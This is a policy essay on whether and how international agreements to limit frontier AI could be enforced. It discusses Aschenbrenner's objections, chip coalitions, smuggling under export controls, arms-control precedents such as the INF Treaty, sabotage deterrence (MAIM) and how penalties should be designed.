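Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks even a short lead could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a widely read 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, he calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because breakout would be too easy and too tempting.

In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people while killing at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner expects vast numbers of automated scientists to turn a lead of a year or two on superintelligence, or perhaps only months, into a comparable advantage. But a secret project would probably have fewer chips to run those scientists on than an open one, so it would progress more slowly. It would also have to build weapons based on its discoveries, and large factories are hard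 to hide. However, Aschenbrenner suggests that hacking alone, which needs no factories, might shut down an enemy's forces, and nobody can rule that out.

Aschenbrenner's next premise is that a treaty-breaker could start a crash programme in secret. A treaty could make this harder by requiring inspections, checks on cloud companies and controls built into chips. For now he is partly right, because present detection methods would probably find the largest sites but could miss smaller ones.

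Aschenbrenner also thinks that any government worried enough to sign would see what it could gain by building superintelligence first, and would fear that its rivals saw this too. That is plausible, but a leader who fears losing control of a superintelligence has less reason to try. Members could also make complying more attractive by sharing the benefits of permitted AI. Governments could still agree on narrower matters, such as preventing misuse, where a cheat has much less to gain.

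A footnote in Aschenbrenner's essay compares two kinds of arms control. American and Soviet negotiators in the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world without any warheads would be less stable, because a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case.

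Negotiators could try to let honest parties respond quickly to cheating by leaving existing chips in place, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might make breakout too fast. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, but honest countries would also have no quick way to resume their own work.

Even if all of Aschenbrenner's premises hold, they show only that a treaty would be unstable, not that it would be worse than a race. His alternative is for democracies to build a lead of about two years and then offer China a deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead, so the United States would first have to more than triple its lead.

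### Would a pause help the least careful?

Another objection is that careful developers would obey a restriction while reckless ones ignored it. Suppose that eighteen of the twenty developers each carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster and two reckless ones carry 32 per cent each. The average is still 5 per cent, and the risk of disaster in an open race is 68 per cent. If only the two reckless developers cheat, the agreement still helps, but it lowers the risk only to 54 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when the cheats were no worse than anyone else.

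A restriction could do harm if a careful developer that finished first would have protected everyone else, for example by stopping the reckless projects. In Gan's model, an open race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader alone obeys a ceiling on its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when the systems are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up. But if the leader instead pauses for a year at the beginning and spends it on safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. The possible harm is therefore a good argument against some ways of slowing down, but not all.

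These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 per cent risk, but the risk rises to 79 per cent if the follower still has to get through the dangerous stage, doing safety research at half the leader's normal rate. An agreement could address this by committing both countries to the same safety research. In Gan's example, that also keeps the pause worthwhile for about six months longer.

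The objection applies most strongly to a country that pauses alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They think a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

### Can a restriction hold without every country?

MIRI argues that a coalition could hold out much longer if it controlled the supply of advanced chips. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and their close partners joined, they could refuse to supply chips and chipmaking machines to everyone else. The coalition would also stop outsiders from renting its members' chips, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

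MIRI would add incentives to join, such as supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful work. Members would ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition and forbid their citizens from funding or assisting banned research anywhere. If an outsider went ahead anyway, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

These measures would bind countries that hadn't agreed to them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would allow only members to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Some governments would resent this, though the coalition might not need their consent.

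If MIRI is right about chips, which countries join matters much more than how many. The plan might lose little if a hundred countries with no advanced chips stayed out, but it could fail if China or Taiwan did.

MIRI lists several weaknesses in its own proposal. Researchers could move to a country outside the coalition, and a member could secretly move its own forbidden work there. Better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, although MIRI thinks this would take a country with little compute many years. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments against joining.

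MIRI's historical examples are mixed. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and if one forbidden AI project could cause a global disaster, even one such failure would be too many. AI chips may be easier to deny than nuclear material, though, because North Korea could mine its own uranium, while no country outside a coalition enforcing the restriction could produce leading chips.

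Members would also want to be able to withdraw if an outsider obtained enough chips anyway. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could prepare to resume before the outsider was ready. But any member could use the same clause to break out lawfully. MIRI's draft instead requires a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, which better protects members against each other but leaves them more exposed to outsiders.

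### A leaky restriction in practice

No government has tried to limit AI training worldwide, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing capacity.

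Trade records point to Malaysia as one likely route around the restrictions. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chemical weapons inspectors look for the same kind of mismatch when they compare states' declarations.

China also has legal sources of compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world's supply. Most of it comes from Chinese-made chips and from foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled compute would be about a quarter of that larger total.

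In May, BIS (2026), the American agency that administers the controls, confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But the rules still allowed a Chinese company to rent remote access to chips that someone else owned in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences intended to restrict such rentals.

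In January 2026, the United States loosened its own controls on chip exports to China by allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026) estimated that this could let up to a million chips into China. That many chips would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply that year.

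Even with these leaks, China has far less compute than the United States. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, argues that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei could increase its output of AI chips a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half as many as Nvidia.

The gap in models has been much narrower. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected this to take another six months. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) said the model highlighted the limits of chip controls.

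Leaks probably helped Moonshot, which reportedly trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell type (OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*). Chinese developers have also adapted, and one commentator told DW that the curbs had forced them to be "more creative and efficient". American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling stronger American models. China's Commerce Ministry says there is no evidence for this (statement published in English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

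By late November, Chinese developers were expecting delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

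If Moonshot is right, closing one large leak could make a restriction much more effective without stopping every smuggler. But the forecast comes from anonymous sources and concerns a complete loss of access, which has not happened. Chips are also only part of the explanation. The Business Times reports that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for a flagship model partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which a follower picks up the leader's ideas adds about three months to its catch-up time, while cutting its own research speed by a quarter adds only one and a half. The two cuts differ in size, but the results suggest that protecting ideas may matter as much as controlling chips.

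Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would have been without export controls, so the seven-month lead does not measure their effect. The United States also imposed the controls without China's agreement, so the Chinese government had no duty to catch smugglers and American inspectors had no right to enter Chinese data centres. An agreement could create both that duty and that right, which should reduce leakage. But a government that decided to cheat could use its intelligence services and its own chip factories, and would be harder to stop than a smuggling company.

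American companies also kept improving their models while the controls were in force, so Chinese developers always had something new to copy. Under a halt by both countries, Chinese developers would not have a steady supply of better American models to copy.

The controls are still useful evidence of how many chips can get past a restriction that a powerful government is trying to enforce. In a year at half their top speed, 660,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for about 200 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. That much leakage may be tolerable if the aim is to keep a rival some months behind, but it would be far too much for a halt meant to prevent even one such run.

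## How should the other parties respond to an AI violation?

A government considering forbidden AI training will try to predict how the other parties would respond if they discovered it. In January 1961, when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?" that even excellent inspections will not deter a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

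### Why detection may not be enough

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) sorted the consequences for a violator into four kinds: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further. He had little faith in world opinion because he thought people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and thought the injured country might drop them to protect other policies.

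Iklé also doubted that purely restorative measures would deter anyone. A violator that escapes detection gains an advantage, and one that inspectors catch is back where it would have been without the agreement. He summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the deterrence formula, this makes the loss from being caught zero, so inspectors would have to catch every violation to remove the incentive to cheat. The argument is weaker if the violator values the agreement, because losing it is itself a punishment, as in the tariff model.

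Iklé therefore wanted injured governments to show that they would go beyond restoration, by spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms race. But elected leaders may prefer to doubt the evidence. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, restated Iklé's reasons for this in an article, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), that the national security adviser recommended to President Reagan. A leader who announces a violation has to convince voters while the violator denies it, and then propose a more expensive policy to replace the one that failed. Talks are usually under way, and an accusation might spoil them. Hesitant allies can also use one another as an excuse. Iklé's example of a reluctant leader was the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who admitted that he had not said Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles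 because he feared losing an election.

Wallop opposed the arms treaties of the time, and democracies do sometimes persist in demanding compliance. The United States pressed the Soviet Union for six years to remove the Krasnoyarsk radar, and succeeded. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares that dispute with three others, over German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq's banned weapons and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation resolved. In the others, the violator generally cared more about its weapons than the enforcers cared about removing them. The paper chose cases in which someone had cheated, so one in four is not a general success rate. But the radar case supports Iklé's main point, because Soviet leaders built the radar despite the likelihood of detection, assuming they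 could live with the American response.

### From a private question to an air strike

The other parties have roughly seven options, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Cost to the responder | Does the restriction survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | Gives a cheat warning and time | Yes |
| Public accusation | May expose intelligence sources and sour relations | Yes, though the violator may dig in |
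| Loss of benefits, such as votes or chip supplies | Some lost trade and cooperation | Usually, unless the violator leaves |
| Matching the violation | The expense of matching it, and a weaker rule | In part |
| Sanctions | Lost trade and quarrels with allies | Yes, but the violator may ignore them |
| Withdrawal | Loses every limit on the violator | Not between two parties |
| Sabotage or force | Risk of retaliation or war | Only if the attack works and the conflict stays small |

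When it is unclear whether a government has violated the agreement, a private query is a suitable response because it lets the government correct an honest mistake without embarrassment. The United States and China could ask such questions through the incident channel they are setting up.

A public accusation depends on evidence that others believe. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that many friendly governments came to distrust American evidence because the administration failed to win support for the charge. He adds that some governments would rather argue about evidence than act on it.

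Withdrawing benefits works only if the violator wants them. The Assad government could do without its vote at the OPCW, while an AI developer would find it much harder to do without new chips.

Sanctions usually require many governments to act, and most may not feel threatened by the violation. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Even two close allies can disagree. Koch and colleagues found that Germany complied more with the Treaty of Versailles when Britain and France acted together, but in the 1920s the two allies disagreed more often than they acted together.

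Force can fail even against a much weaker state. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and Koch and colleagues judge that the bombing was counterproductive.

### How the INF Treaty ended

The United States tried several of these responses when it accused Russia of breaking the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. Inspections ended ten years later.

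American officials first raised a suspicious new cruise missile with Russia in 2013. According to *A Forced Decision* (2025), a Moscow Times op-ed that argues the American case, they raised it more than thirty times and gave Russia the dates and coordinates of test flights. The United States made the accusation public in July 2014. Russia denied it and replied the same month that an American missile launcher, the Mk-41, violated the treaty, according to the timeline in NTI's *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019). In 2015 the Obama administration considered economic and military responses but took none publicly.

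The Trump administration then responded in two different ways. In February 2018 it announced that it would pursue a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, partly to answer Russia's violation. The INF ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) explains. The United States could therefore offset Russia's gain without breaking the treaty or ending its ban on ground-launched missiles.

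In October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. This surprised many observers because the administration had adopted a strategy for bringing Russia back into compliance less than a year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. In December the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Shortly before the deadline, Russia displayed the disputed missile's launchers, canisters and drawings, but not the missile itself, according to the Polish institute PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It would reconsider if Russia complied before then, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Suspends Compliance With INF Treaty, Gives Russia 6 Months* (2019). Russia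 also suspended the treaty and announced that it would develop two missile systems of the kind the treaty banned. The treaty ended on 2 August.

The White House defended the decision by saying, "Violations must have consequences." But the main consequence for Russia was that it could now openly build any number of the missiles it had been building secretly. The American government's argument that only the United States was still obeying the treaty was a serious one. Yet Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. If the treaty was part of the reason it hadn't deployed more, the treaty was still effective despite the violation.

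The United States responded more narrowly when Russia suspended New START in 2023. It stopped sending Russia data and notifications that the treaty required, but kept to the limits on weapons. Russia therefore lost some of the same kinds of information it was withholding from the United States.

If one party to an AI agreement shut inspectors out of a data centre, the others could close a comparable site of their own to its inspectors and keep following every other rule. Matching a forbidden training run would be riskier. It might stop the violator from getting ahead, but if each run carried a serious chance of disaster, the response would double the number of dangerous runs.

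### Why heavier penalties can backfire

Even a government that intends to comply may refuse to join an agreement with frightening penalties, because inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent.

Suppose a state gains 10 from honest membership, after the costs of complying, and nothing from staying outside. Cheating would bring it another 20 before any penalty. The agreement penalises 50 per cent of cheats and, by mistake, 5 per cent of honest members. A penalty *F* deters cheating if

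(0.50 − 0.05) × *F* > 20,

so it must exceed about 44. The state will join only if

0.05 × *F* < 10,

so the penalty must also be below 200. Anything between those two figures will work.

Now suppose the agreement wrongly penalises 20 per cent of honest members. The penalty would have to exceed 67 to deter cheating but stay below 50 to attract members, so no penalty could do both. False accusations make membership riskier and also weaken deterrence, because complying no longer protects a state from punishment. If better detection caught 80 per cent of cheats, any penalty between about 33 and 50 would work again, even with the same rate of false accusations.

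A larger gain from cheating also narrows the range of workable penalties. If 5 per cent of honest members were wrongly penalised and half the cheats were caught, deterring a state that could gain 100 by cheating would take a penalty above 222. The state would not join if the penalty were above 200, so no penalty would work. A restriction on AI that governments consider decisive might therefore fail even if its inspectors rarely accused honest members. Members could widen the range again by making membership more valuable or by making it less attractive to stay out, as MIRI proposes.

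The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how serious a mistake about a violation can be. The United States and Britain invaded because they believed Iraq was hiding large stocks of banned weapons. According to Koch and colleagues, the invaders then discovered that Iraq had destroyed virtually all of them, most soon after the 1991 war. Iraq had still broken its duty to account for the weapons, and its secrecy strengthened the suspicion. But it was punished as if it had hidden an arsenal, a much larger violation than hiding records.

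### A treaty with deadlines

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, which would halt work towards superintelligence, sets out how members would respond. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can turn to a 15-member Executive Council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. By a simple majority, the Council can impose more monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

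Under the draft, a majority of the fifteen members can also order a challenge inspection, and the suspected site must open within 24 hours. In one respect this is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. A powerful state could block an inspection under the draft by persuading eight members to oppose it.

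MIRI's escalation ends with protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty's rules. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions. It must publicly explain what it is targeting and under what conditions it will stop, and the Council reviews the action. Other members promise not to retaliate.

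The draft does not require the Council to approve an attack beforehand, so one government could judge the evidence and strike on its own. It also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. Attacks must be proportionate, but that presumption could make a fairly small violation look like a reason for war. The promise not to retaliate is probably the weakest provision. A nuclear power that had just lost a data centre to foreign missiles would be unlikely to feel bound by it, and a country outside the treaty would not have made it.

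### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that threats of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example by hacking its data centres. They would want to do so because a state that built superintelligence could threaten them if it controlled the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control (AI Safety Newsletter, *Superintelligence Strategy*).

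Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues object that the threat may not deter. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well carry on. This closely resembles Iklé's objection to restorative measures. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state under threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. If the state carried on anyway, it would also reveal its intentions, and rivals could then justify stronger steps.

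Another dispute is about timing. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as a red line that justifies sabotage. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, warns that such research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months or years, and that states with good information could set earlier red lines.

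Rehman and colleagues also fear that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger exists but blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would tempt states to attack with or without their proposal. To reduce the danger, they recommend inspections, continuing talks and gradually stronger responses. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. If so, sabotage as a last resort could support an AI agreement.

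Destroying data centres would work best against large, visible projects. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the fact that leading developers need data centres too big and hot to hide easily underground. But if the compute limit were low, the hardware needed to violate it could fit in a shipping container, which the other parties would have to find first. Destroying a data centre also does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

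### Keeping chips in reserve

MIRI expects that members with their own chips might abandon an agreement and join the race if they doubted they could stop a forbidden project. An agreement could plan for this by letting members keep some chips that are switched off but ready to use. A government that knew its rivals could quickly catch up would have less reason to cheat.

Suppose a cheat has been running *h* hidden chips for *d* months, and an honest party then switches on *R* equally good ones. If both keep going, the honest party will match the cheat's total computing after

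*t* = *h* × *d* ÷ (*R* − *h*) months.

If the cheat has run 100,000 chips for a year, an honest party with a million chips in reserve would catch up in about six weeks, while one with 200,000 would need another year. These estimates count only computing, and the cheat may also have found better algorithms that the honest party would have to rediscover.

Inspectors could watch the reserve continuously, as the draft treaty requires for chips that owners have to switch off. But a government could also use a reserve large enough to respond to a breakout to start one itself. And the reserve helps only if governments mainly fear falling behind, not if they fear losing control of superintelligence.

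### Penalties that no state can veto

Russia's vetoes protected Syria in the Security Council for years. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem by making the return of UN sanctions the default. If any party to the agreement complained to the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

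Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they rejected it as unlawful, and the procedure could not make them enforce the sanctions. It also did not restore the limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and Arms Control Today (2025) reported that autumn that talks had stalled.

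An AI agreement could apply the same idea to benefits. For instance, each member's access to new chips or shared computing clusters could expire every six months unless inspectors certified that the member was cooperating. The penalty would need no vote, so the violator's allies could not block it. However, the states that supply the chips would still have to stop deliveries.

Automatic penalties are dangerous when the evidence is uncertain, since they leave less time for a second check. They are better suited to facts that are hard to dispute, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. A disputed sign of a hidden training run should lead to an automatic inspection instead.

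### Is there time to respond?

The United States and Russia argued about one missile for six years, but an AI violation could happen much faster. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in just under four months. Under the draft treaty, waiting for an explanation and then for access could take six days, plus the time the Council needs to vote. That is fast enough to interrupt the larger run before it exceeds its limit, but not the smaller one. Even if the Council ordered an inspection at once, the site would still have 24 hours to admit inspectors.

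Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden training run after developers have trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences that escalate gradually, such as closer inspection and then loss of market access.

The fastest response should be reversible. The draft treaty would let its inspectorate pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities. If inspectors could also pause suspicious data centres, an innocent owner would lose a few days of computing, but inspectors would have time to check the evidence before anyone decided on sanctions or force. This power would not help with a site that nobody had found or a government that refused to switch off its chips, though such a refusal would itself be an obvious violation.

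Koch and colleagues advise governments to identify likely violations and choose their responses before they sign. Leaders may be reluctant to admit that they are preparing for cheating, but preparing openly can help deter it. Negotiators can also fail to anticipate the violation that occurs. American officials had thought the Soviet Union very unlikely to build an illegal early-warning radar because they were almost certain to detect it. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered a permanent "red team" to work out how the Soviet Union might evade its agreements. Koch and colleagues want a new red team to start work before negotiations begin.

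The parties to an AI agreement would need to decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach, who judges the evidence, how long the accused has to answer and which chips must stop running in the meantime. They should also agree on how a violator can end the penalty, for example by handing over its hidden chips and admitting inspectors. A violator that expected the same punishment whether or not it took these steps would have little reason to stop.
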